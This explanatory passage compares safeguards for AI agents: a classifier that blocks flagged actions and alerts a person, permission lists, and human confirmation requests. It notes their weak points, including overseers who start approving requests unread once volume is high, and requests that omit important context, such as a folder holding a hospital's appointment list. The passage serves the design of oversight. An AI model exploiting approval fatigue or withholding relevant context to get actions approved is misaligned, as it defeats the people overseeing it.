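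Other safeguards permit every action except those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks flagged actions before they run and alerts a person. A classifier like this interferes much less with ordinary work than a permission list does, but it has to recognise a danger to stop it, whereas a permission list also stops dangers that nobody thought of.

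With confirmation requests, a person acts as the mentor. The person can let the agent book an appointment on a new website without giving it permanent access to that site, so confirmation requests block less of the agent's useful work than an allowlist does. But answering them takes time. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 5% of them are unfamiliar, it makes 100 requests, which take 50 minutes to answer at 30 seconds each. After the first few dozen, the person may start approving requests without reading them.

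The request also has to include the right information. The hospital's staff have answered yes 40 times to "Open the shared folder to the contractor?" They would probably answer differently if the request said that the folder contains tomorrow's appointment list, but the agent has to know that the list matters in order to mention it.
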